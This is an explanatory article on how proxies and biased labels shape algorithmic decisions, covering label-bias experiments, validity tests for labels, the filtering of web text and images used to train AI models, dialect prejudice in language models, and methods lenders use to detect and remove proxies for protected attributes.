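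To create underrepresentation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels (such as "good credit risk" or "has the disease") to negative. They measured how well the other features served as proxies for group membership by training a second model to predict people's group from them, scored on the same 0.5 to 1 scale as the models that predicted race from X-rays. In some runs they also removed the strongest proxies one at a time.

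They trained each model ten times and tested it on unaltered data. The last four columns below show the gap between the groups in the share of truly positive cases the model found, in percentage points.

| Data and attribute | Proxy strength | No added fault | Whole group deleted | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
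| Local crime, race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Deleting a whole group usually made little difference, which surprised the researchers. Label bias did much more damage, and was worst when combined with strong proxies. Changing all the labels is an extreme case, but changing 20% still widened the gap in seven of the eight comparisons, by 3 to 13 points. The smallest increases could be due to chance.

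Proxies matter here because they affect whose predictions the label errors distort. If the features reveal who belongs to the mislabelled group, the model can learn from the false negatives to lower its predictions for that group alone. If the features reveal little about membership, the false negatives lower predictions for everybody. The gap between groups then stays small, but both can be harmed. In the employment, credit and reoffending data, the models also found fewer of the positive cases in the advantaged group.

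The paper suggests that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence for this is thin. With 20% of labels changed, deleting the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the change was larger than the variation between repeated runs in only one of them. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and they recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing models.

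The researchers' test data were also "unbiased" only in the sense that nobody had tampered with them. The reoffending labels, for instance, already contained whatever bias the police had introduced. Most developers are in a worse position, because their training and test data usually share the same faulty labels, so a model that reproduces the fault will look accurate.

### Choosing between imperfect labels

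A developer could fairly reply that every label is a proxy. Diagnosed chronic conditions are also only a proxy for need, since a patient whom no doctor has examined has no diagnoses. The hospital still has to choose which patients get its places, and doctors choosing without an algorithm would rely on the same incomplete records.

Jacobs and Wallach accept that measurement always involves assumptions. Even measuring someone's height means deciding whether shoes count and how to measure people who use wheelchairs. But they treat validity as a matter of degree, so one label can be better than another for a given purpose. They set out one test of reliability and seven of validity.

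| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct hasn't changed? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income ranks a chief executive above a barista in social status |
| Content validity | Does the measurement cover the construct and nothing else? | Spending reflects access to care as well as health |
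| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something it shouldn't? | Spending differs by race among equally ill patients |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the label nor the model? | Patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health |
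| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know about the construct? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but students from rich families are an exception |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Teachers started teaching to the test |

Agreement between measures can be misleading. COMPAS would probably agree with other scores that use arrests because they share its main fault. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to AI models that judge other models' output, and two of these judges could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

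A stronger check is to obtain a better measurement for a small number of people. Coots and colleagues did the equivalent for diabetes, using a national health survey with about 18,000 suitable participants. They based their label on both the survey's own blood test and people's answers about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. The answers alone would have missed people who had diabetes but little access to doctors.

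The choice of who gets the better measurement can bias the data. Hospitals often record an outcome only for patients whom a doctor decided to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem in the diagnosis of acute heart disease. If doctors are slower to test one group, its undetected cases may end up in the data as healthy patients, or not at all. Medical statisticians have known this problem as verification bias since at least 1983. A hospital can avoid it by choosing at random whom to test. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that even a sample too small to train a model can help a developer decide which features to keep.

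The developer can then train the same model on each candidate label and compare whom it selects, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the three labels from the hospital study using only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased label. A better measure of offending may be impossible to get, so the best available check is to simulate true offending under several assumptions and see whether the choice of features stays the same.

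These tests cannot determine what a hospital's programme is for, so its managers have to choose an aim before anyone can test whether a label serves it. Total cost is a defensible label if the aim is to save money, but a poor one if the aim is to help the sickest patients. Neither cost nor illness identifies the patients who would benefit most.

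## How do proxies decide what text and images AI models are trained on?

Developers of language models have no direct record of which web pages are worth learning from, just as hospitals have no direct record of medical need. Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a great deal of boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech. The archive is too large for a team to read, so developers filter it with programs that rely on proxies. For example, a program may treat an obscene word as a sign that a page is abusive, or resemblance to Wikipedia as a sign of good writing.

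Developers usually combine several of these steps, not always in this order:

1. A language identifier estimates how likely it is that a page is in English, and the developer drops pages below a cut-off.
2. Simple rules remove debris, such as lines with no final punctuation mark and pages with fewer than five sentences.
3. A blocklist removes every page that contains a forbidden word.
4. A quality classifier scores the pages, and the developer keeps the ones with the highest scores.

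### Blocklists and language identification

The makers of C4, a dataset used to train language models, borrowed a list of obscene words that was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases as people typed. They left the list unedited and deleted any page that contained even one word on it, which removed about 30 million of the 395 million pages still in the dataset.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnic group, and some of the deleted pages discussed same-sex marriage.

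The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages in African American English, a variety with its own grammatical rules that many, but not all, African Americans speak. It removed 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of pages in English associated with white Americans.

These percentages depend on a program that estimates a page's dialect and was trained on tweets and census data about race. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 of the C4 pages that the program had assigned to it. They found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the pages, depending on the program's confidence, and the share was lowest where the program was most confident. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% is therefore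 a poor estimate of how much genuine African American English the blocklist removed. But all the grammatical features detected by a second program, such as the "be" in "He be driving", were rarer after the blocklist was applied.

Language identification can exclude people who write in English. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the creators describe who they are and often where they live. They ran ten filters on a page from each site. When they discarded the lowest-scoring pages, one language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, even though every page had passed an earlier test for English. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, while others contained English that the programs misjudged because it was full of foreign names. Pages from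 Asia still got the lowest English scores after the researchers allowed for topic and length.

Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters removed more of organisations' pages than of individuals'. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

### What a quality score measures

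A developer builds a quality classifier by training a program to tell whether a page came from a chosen reference collection or from ordinary web text. The label records only the page's source, so it is an outcome proxy for quality. For GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, the reference collection consisted of web pages popular on Reddit, books and Wikipedia.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a score would be if the classifier worked perfectly. It would equal a page's probability in the reference collection, divided by the sum of that probability and its probability in the ordinary web text. Here is an example with invented figures:

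| Kind of page | Share of the reference collection | Share of the web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 20% | 5% | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 |
| Opera review | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8 |
| Personal blog | 2% | 18% | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 |

The reference collection has ten times as many blogs as opera reviews, but the opera reviews score higher because they are so rare outside it. The score does not depend on whether a page is true or well written.

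In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and tested it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The words in an article carried some of the same information as a postcode, which the filter wasn't given.

Each factor had a modest effect. Other things being equal, doubling local home values or quadrupling the size of the school was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a newspaper's average score. Newspapers in entirely rural counties scored about 7 points lower than those in entirely urban ones. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect on individual articles, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher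 than those about food.

The scores also don't agree with other measures of quality, so they fail the kind of validity test that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. For essays by people learning English, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

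Many developers now ask a large language model to rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train a small classifier to copy the ratings. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, chose its pages this way. This method is closer to a judgement of content, but style still affects the result. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Across three classifiers, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

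Part of the problem comes from the ratings that the classifiers copy. When students applied the same written criteria to 100 pages, their scores were 0.77 points lower on average than the language model's. However, the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the sample wasn't typical.

### Do newer filters show the same pattern?

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters that screen text for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference.

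The team also searched 12 collections of training text. African American English made up about 0.03% of the pages in FineWeb, a general web collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset selected for educational content. The dialect program's mistakes affect both figures, but those mistakes would have to differ greatly between the collections to explain a thirtyfold gap. Subject matter probably explains some of the gap, since people seldom write textbooks in the dialect.

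The pattern for gender depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified people named in samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and counted how many of those mentions each of seven filters removed. The table shows results for four of the filters. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
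|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| A hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality, with Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, with pages popular on Reddit as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The filters that target harmful text removed more mentions of women than of men, while the quality filters removed more mentions of men, and far more mentions overall than the harm filters did. The harm filters removed more mentions of women partly because of the kind of text they are meant to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

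Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that quality is a bad proxy for safety. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. Some developers nevertheless rely on a quality filter to remove abuse. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers did not run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu because they considered its pages already filtered. That may be safe, since FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier differs from the filters Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, but it needs checking.

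Outsiders can rarely check how a language model's training data was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that the recent ones usually describe their filters only in general terms, if at all.

### Pictures and captions

Models that connect images with text learn from pictures and captions from websites. Many captions are useless, so developers often filter the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how closely a picture and its text match. This score is an outcome proxy for whether a pair is a good training example.

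*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) tested this filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, a public collection, and kept the top 30%. English captions passed 48% of the time, which raised their share of the data from about 36% to about 57%. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those that mentioned other identities. Among pictures with a single face, a commercial program counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

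Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups with little data lose a larger share of it. But race did not follow that pattern. Pictures that the researchers' method classed as showing Black people passed most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian people, even though white people made up two-thirds of the total. The method relied on CLIP's own measure of which faces are alike, so it may have misclassified many of them. The study also does not establish that CLIP treats otherwise identical pictures differently, because some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

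*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), a paper on image filters, warns that a model that picks its own training data tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned, which could favour popular views over minority ones. The paper suggests filtering some subgroups less strictly than others. That would require knowing each example's subgroup, and the dialect program's errors show how unreliable guesses about subgroups can be.

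### What filtering is good for

Developers have strong reasons to filter. Nait Saada and colleagues found that small language models generally answered school science questions better as their training data became more selective. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) reports that removing up to 25% of the data line by line raised accuracy on a test of common sense. The benefit extends beyond English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares two filters for Arabic text, and the educational filter produced the more accurate model despite keeping about a fifth less text.

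How much filtering helps depends on the reference collection and on the test. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), filtering with one reference collection improved on unfiltered text, while filtering with another, based on FineWeb-Edu's ratings, made no difference. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) describes filters that raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 8 percentage points with a quarter of the image data, but left average performance across 38 tasks almost unchanged.

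Deas and colleagues make a similar point about dialect. The usual tests of language models draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American English. A filter could remove nearly all of the dialect without lowering a model's test scores, so good scores aren't proof that the removal did no harm.

The case for removing abuse is even stronger. Researchers found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge image collection, and its makers withdrew it in December 2023. The filters in use are too weak to remove such material reliably. Hong and colleagues found explicit captions in CommonPool even after its makers had filtered it for sexual content. C4's blocklist removed many offensive and stereotyped pages in African American English, as intended, but the native speakers thought that 28.9% of the remaining pages were inappropriate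 for a language model to produce. They often disagreed about which ones.

Keeping more of a group's text in a dataset doesn't automatically help its members. Deas and colleagues judged that many of the pages with features of African American English were not written by native speakers, and some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect. Some writers would also rather not have models trained on their work.

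None of these studies measures how much accuracy a model would lose with a fairer filter. Some counted which groups' text filters remove, and others trained models on differently filtered text, but none did both. A direct test would be to train one model on text from an ordinary filter and another on the same amount of text from a filter adjusted to keep more African American English, then compare them on standard tests and on tests in that dialect.

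The closest evidence comes from computer-generated pictures of objects. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026), filtering with CLIP favoured typical examples and gave much worse results than other methods, including one that treated typical and unusual examples equally. So keeping variety doesn't always reduce accuracy, but results from unusual pictures of objects are weak evidence about minority dialects.

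### Dialect as a proxy for race

People who use African American English also use language models, and employers or landlords may use models to assess these people's writing. Dialect can then act as an input proxy for race even if nobody mentions it. As with the X-rays, deleting a column can't remove the proxy, because the information is in the wording.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models for this prejudice using a method from research on human listeners. They gave each model pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English ("they be feelin too real") and one in standard American English ("they feel too real"). They asked each model what the writer was like and compared how strongly it linked various adjectives to the two versions. Results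 were similar when the texts differed in meaning.

The adjectives came from studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. GPT-4 linked the dialect most closely to "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any the human studies had recorded.

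The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death. The decisions were hypothetical and based on very little text, so they don't establish how often a real employer's system would make the same mistake. But a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could not adequately explain the stereotypes, and texts with more features of African American English produced stronger ones. Larger models were no less prejudiced. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and polite, improved what models said about African Americans but not what they inferred from the dialect.

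Later tests have found the same prejudice in other models, with some differences. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model also described African Americans negatively when asked about them directly, so the positive direct answers that Hofmann and colleagues found aren't universal. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate writers on a scale, and the bias was greater when the prompt included both dialect versions of a text. This matters for hiring because an employer might ask a model to compare two applicants.

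Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on adjectives relevant to housing. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. The models associated each variety with different stereotypes, which suggests they weren't just marking down anything non-standard.

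Filters may contribute to this prejudice, because a model trained on little of a dialect, much of it song lyrics or imitations, has a poor basis for judging the people who use it. But the prejudice could also come from the text that filters keep, since many people hold the same stereotypes and write them down. These experiments compare finished models, so they can't separate the two explanations. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to a later stage of training as another possible source. It cites research finding that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on average with African American English. If reward models do add to the prejudice, a developer who fixed the web filters could still bring some of it back at this later stage.

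## How can proxies be found, and does removing them help?

American lenders have more practice than most organisations at looking for proxies, because fair-lending law gives them a reason to. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed people who test credit models. Every interviewee at a regulated institution described a team that does this testing, which usually starts with someone reading through the list of features.

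### Expert review and correlation

Reviewers ask whether a feature is a protected attribute or an obvious stand-in for one, and whether it has an intuitive link to repaying a loan. Firms often record the answers in red, yellow and green lists. Modellers may not use red features, yellow features need more analysis, and green features have a clear link to credit. Reviewers can draw on knowledge that the data don't contain, but they catch only the proxies they can think of. In the German credit data, for example, being single and wanting a car loan together reveal that a borrower is a man, which few people would suspect from reading a list of columns.

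Analysts then measure how strongly each feature goes with group membership. In the table of eight loans, the correlation between living in the North and belonging to group A is 0.5, where 0 means no straight-line link and 1 means a perfect one. Mutual information expresses a link as a reduction in uncertainty, and it also picks up links that don't follow a straight line. For a feature X and a group Z, it is

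I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z))],

summed over every combination of values. Guessing one of the eight borrowers' groups with no information is a coin toss, which counts as one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the postcode lowers that to 0.81 bits, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

When applied to one column at a time, both measures miss proxies that work only in combination, like district and home ownership in the earlier example. They also average over the whole population, so a value that identifies a few people with near certainty has little effect on the result.

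There is also no agreed level at which a correlation becomes a problem. One interviewee complained that regulators gave no "concrete, crispy, guidance". In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that nearly every commonly used feature correlates somewhat with a protected attribute, and that using even a strongly correlated feature can be legitimate, as with education in hiring.

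### Predicting the group, and tracing causes

An auditor can catch combinations of features that act as proxies by training a second model to predict people's group from all the features, which is how *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured the strength of proxies. A high score proves that the features contain information about group, but it doesn't show which features carry that information or whether the bank's model uses it. Such a model identified patients' gender almost perfectly from the chest X-rays, yet the diagnostic model found disease about equally often in men and women before the researchers tampered with its training data. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different kind of model might find a pattern that the auditor's model missed.

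Auditors can use causal methods to investigate why a feature predicts the outcome. These methods start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) draws one for a Federal Reserve definition that counts a feature as a proxy only if its link with the outcome runs entirely through group membership. An auditor can check this by testing whether the feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same group.

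By this definition, district is a proxy at the invented bank whose old lenders ignored where people lived. Savings are not a proxy at the second bank, because they raised the chance of repaying by 10 points within each group. But the model without the group column made savings worth 22 points, and the extra 12 points came from the difference between the groups. The definition misses this.

More ambitious causal methods sort the paths from race to the outcome into fair and unfair ones, then estimate how a decision would change if race's influence changed only along the unfair paths. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) objects that these methods assume the causal graph is known and depend on telling fair paths from unfair ones. Suppose race affects where people live, which affects their schooling and then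 their income. People who disagree about whether a bank may use income will label that path differently, and the graph doesn't show which label is right.

Sonna and Grastien use logic instead of statistics, and explain one decision at a time. Their algorithm starts with all the known features of an applicant and removes them one by one. It puts a feature back if someone who shared only the remaining features could get a different decision. The features left at the end are enough to guarantee the decision.

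Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, whom a model accepts because of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his being single and his wanting a car. Gender isn't on the list, but everyone in the dataset who fits the list is a man. An applicant could understand this kind of explanation more easily than a correlation. The method requires background knowledge about which combinations never occur, and Sonna and Grastien prove that it finds no proxies if that knowledge leaves out the protected attribute. The rule must also hold without exception. If the dataset had included just one woman who was single and borrowing for a car, the method would no longer have counted that pair of features as a proxy, although it would have revealed gender almost as well.

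### The distributional proxy test

Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposed a new test to catch proxies that reveal only some members of a group. It examines one feature and one group at a time:

1. Find the group's base rate, π.
2. Divide the feature into regions. For a category such as country of birth, each value is a region. For a number such as income, the auditor can use ten bands with equal numbers of people.
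3. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region, and take the highest.
4. Flag the feature if that share is at least T = Bπ/(1−π+Bπ).

B is the strength of evidence that the auditor requires. Group members must be at least B times as likely as everyone else to fall in the region. If B is 19, a group that makes up half the population starts at odds of 1 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, or a 95% share of the region. A group that makes up 3% of the population starts at 3 to 97 and must reach 57 to 97, or a share of about 37%.

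| Base rate | Threshold with B = 3 | Threshold with B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 37% |
| 20% | 43% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

If auditors demanded a 95% share for every group, a feature would count as a proxy for the rarest of these three only if it had values about 614 times as likely among members as among non-members. Sharma's formula removes that obstacle, but when it flags a region for a small group, most of the people there may be non-members.

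Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records with a base rate of 20%. The table shows average results for features designed to be strong proxies, with a true B of 40. The last column shows how well the feature ranks members above non-members, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the feature reveals the group | Highest group share | Correlation | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
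| Steadily, from low values to high | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Only in the fifth of ten bands | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Only through a value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

All three pass the threshold of 0.826, while correlation barely detects the second and third. Mutual information scores the second about half as high as the first and the third about a twentieth as high, so no single cut-off would treat the three alike.

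The ranking score is a weaker alternative than it could have been because it orders people by the feature's raw value. A trained model that could identify the fifth band would score about 0.72 on the second feature.

The second trial used Adult, an American census dataset popular in fairness research. The test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being a man and "wife" for being a woman. It also flagged domestic work in private households, where 94% of the 242 workers in the data were women. As proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander, a group that made up 3.1% of the data, it flagged birth in countries including China, India and Vietnam. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States higher than any of these, though only 1% of the American-born belonged to the group.

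The test did not flag being married to a civilian spouse as a proxy for being a man. Of the 22,379 people in this category, 89% were men, but men were only about four times as likely as women to be in it. Using this category could change far more of a model's decisions than using domestic work could.

The same thing happens with the proxies described earlier. In the invented bank where district doubled the approval gap, group A was four times as likely as group B to live in the north, so district passes when B is set at 19. Each of the 25 weak features that together restored 17 points of the gap has a B of 1.5. At DUO, the Dutch student grant agency, non-European students made up 63.3% of students at the two lowest vocational levels and 22% of all grant holders. That is a B of about 6, so a test set at 19 would have passed a criterion for which the government later apologised. A test set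 at 3 would have flagged both that criterion and the district.

The result therefore depends heavily on a threshold the organisation chooses. Sharma suggests using features that people already accept as a guide, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. A lender could follow this advice and set a threshold that allows every feature it already uses. Upstart funded the research, has applied for patents on parts of the method, and would benefit commercially if lenders adopted it.

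Sharma acknowledges that features that each pass a test on their own can still reveal a person's group when combined. The idea of measuring proxy capacity comes from *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, which warns against using its framework to certify that a model carries no risk of direct discrimination.

### Deleting, adjusting or neutralising

Lenders usually respond to a proxy by deleting it. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) describes the reasoning behind this as perhaps the most lenient reading of American credit law, in which a model is presumed fair if its inputs include neither protected attributes nor proxies for them.

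Most of the practitioners in *The Fair Lending Model* who looked for less discriminatory models used drop-one. They removed a feature, retrained the model, and checked whether the gap between groups had shrunk. As the phone-network example showed, the remaining features can supply much of the same information as the one removed. A few firms go further and build thousands of candidate models, then choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

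Removing proxies can help when the labels are biased. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the researchers corrupted the labels of a disadvantaged group, then removed the strongest proxies one after another. The corrupted labels widened the gap less as more proxies were removed. The benefit was larger in the income data, where other features strongly predicted gender, than in the employment data, where the proxies for race were weak.

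Removing proxies makes a model less accurate, since many proxies are also relevant to the decision. Lenders disagree about how much accuracy they can give up. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a model's score was meaningful. Another asked why firms let a model's performance drift by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

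Sharma's alternative is to adjust the feature. For instance, a long credit history can reveal that someone is old. A bank could cap the recorded length at 15 years, which would hide the ages of its oldest customers but still distinguish two years of history from ten. Sharma automates this with a second model, the adjuster, which adds a correction to each person's value. It learns corrections that lower the highest group share while changing the feature as little as possible. The adjuster needs group data for training, but not to score new applicants.

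In the artificial data, the adjuster lowered the highest group share by between 35% and 72%, and every feature that had failed the test then passed. The failing features that were strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy they had added to the model.

Sharma also tried the method on 2018 census data from California, predicting who earned more than $50,000. With B set at 3, education narrowly failed the test as a proxy for "some other race", but it would have passed easily with B at 19. Deleting education lowered the model's score from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster cut the highest group share from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added. Adding enough random noise to make education about as unrevealing as the adjusted version removed the benefit of including it.

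These results show that a feature can be made to reveal less about a person's group with little loss of accuracy. The experiments didn't measure whether predictions became fairer between groups. The adjuster calculates its corrections from other features that together reveal the group, and the model keeps those features. A refused applicant might also struggle to understand a decision based on altered data about their education.

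The third remedy, from Pope and Sydnor, is to train with the protected attribute and then give every applicant the average group membership. The remedies can be compared using the savings example, in which lenders used to charge group B more interest, which put its repayment rate 20 points below group A's. Suppose first that lenders have stopped doing this, and that 80% of people with savings and 70% of those without now repay in both groups. Then suppose instead that the practice continues. The last two columns give the average prediction error in percentage points.

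| What the bank does | With savings | Without savings | Gap in average prediction | Error if the difference has stopped | Error if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes group only | 86% | 64% | 13.2 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Deletes group and savings | 75% | 75% | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Trains with group, then neutralises it | 80% | 70% | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Uses group in every prediction | A 90%, B 70% | A 80%, B 60% | 26 | 10 | 0 |

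Neutralising gives perfect predictions if the unequal treatment has ended. If it continues, the most accurate model is one that openly marks down group B for the way lenders treat it. The bank can't tell from its old records which of these situations it is in. (Sharma's adjuster has no row because it needs other features to work from.)

Many lenders couldn't try the third remedy without reorganising. They keep group data away from the people who build models, so that nobody is tempted to use race as an input. Some of the modellers interviewed weren't allowed to see the results of fairness tests. One practitioner described colleagues who were told to change a model but had no way of knowing how to change it.

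### When leaving the attribute out does harm

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fair decisions sometimes require using the protected attribute itself. Their example is COMPAS, whose risk scores ignore gender. In Broward County, Florida, more than 60% of men with a score of seven reoffended, compared with fewer than half of women with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who detained everybody above a fixed score would therefore jail some women who posed less risk than men who went free. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016.

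*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar case for race. Using data on college admissions, it found that including race in the predictions could make admissions both fairer and more efficient. Suppose, for example, that coaching adds 10 points to the test scores of applicants in group A but doesn't help them with university work. A model that ignores race will treat a score of 70 the same from anyone, while one that includes race will learn that 70 from group B predicts the same grades as 80 from group A. A college that uses the second model will admit more people from group B, and its students will get better grades.

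Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a college which cares about equity should still make the most accurate predictions it can, and express its preference afterwards, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. (In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions.)

Adding the attribute doesn't always favour the disadvantaged group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform whose pricing algorithm doesn't use race or gender. If the platform had judged risk equally well for everyone, it should have made similar profits on each group. It earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women were paying too much for their level of risk. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic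 and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers were paying too little for theirs.

The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers built a model from the same features. The model overestimated default rates for women and underestimated them for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. This change would also have raised approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black borrowers, whose interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points on average. Leaving out race and gender had therefore harmed women and given Black borrowers cheaper loans.

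A lender that compared only the models' overall accuracy would have missed all of this. The model without race and gender scored 0.665 and the one with them scored 0.667, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

All three arguments for including the attribute depend on accurate labels. COMPAS counts new arrests, so if police are less likely to arrest women than men for the same conduct, some of the difference between what a score of seven means for a woman and for a man is label bias. At the invented bank that trained its model on past approvals, deleting the group column removed 19.2 of the 30 points by which the old lenders had disadvantaged group B. With the column included, the model would have reproduced all 30. Deleting the attribute protects people when the labels record prejudice, but it can hurt them when the labels are accurate and a feature means different things for different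 groups.

### Guessing group from names and addresses

All these tests and remedies except expert review require knowing who belongs to which group, or at least what the features reveal about group membership. *Race-Aware Algorithms* notes that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. But American law forbids lenders to collect most of this information from people applying for credit other than a mortgage, so lenders estimate it.

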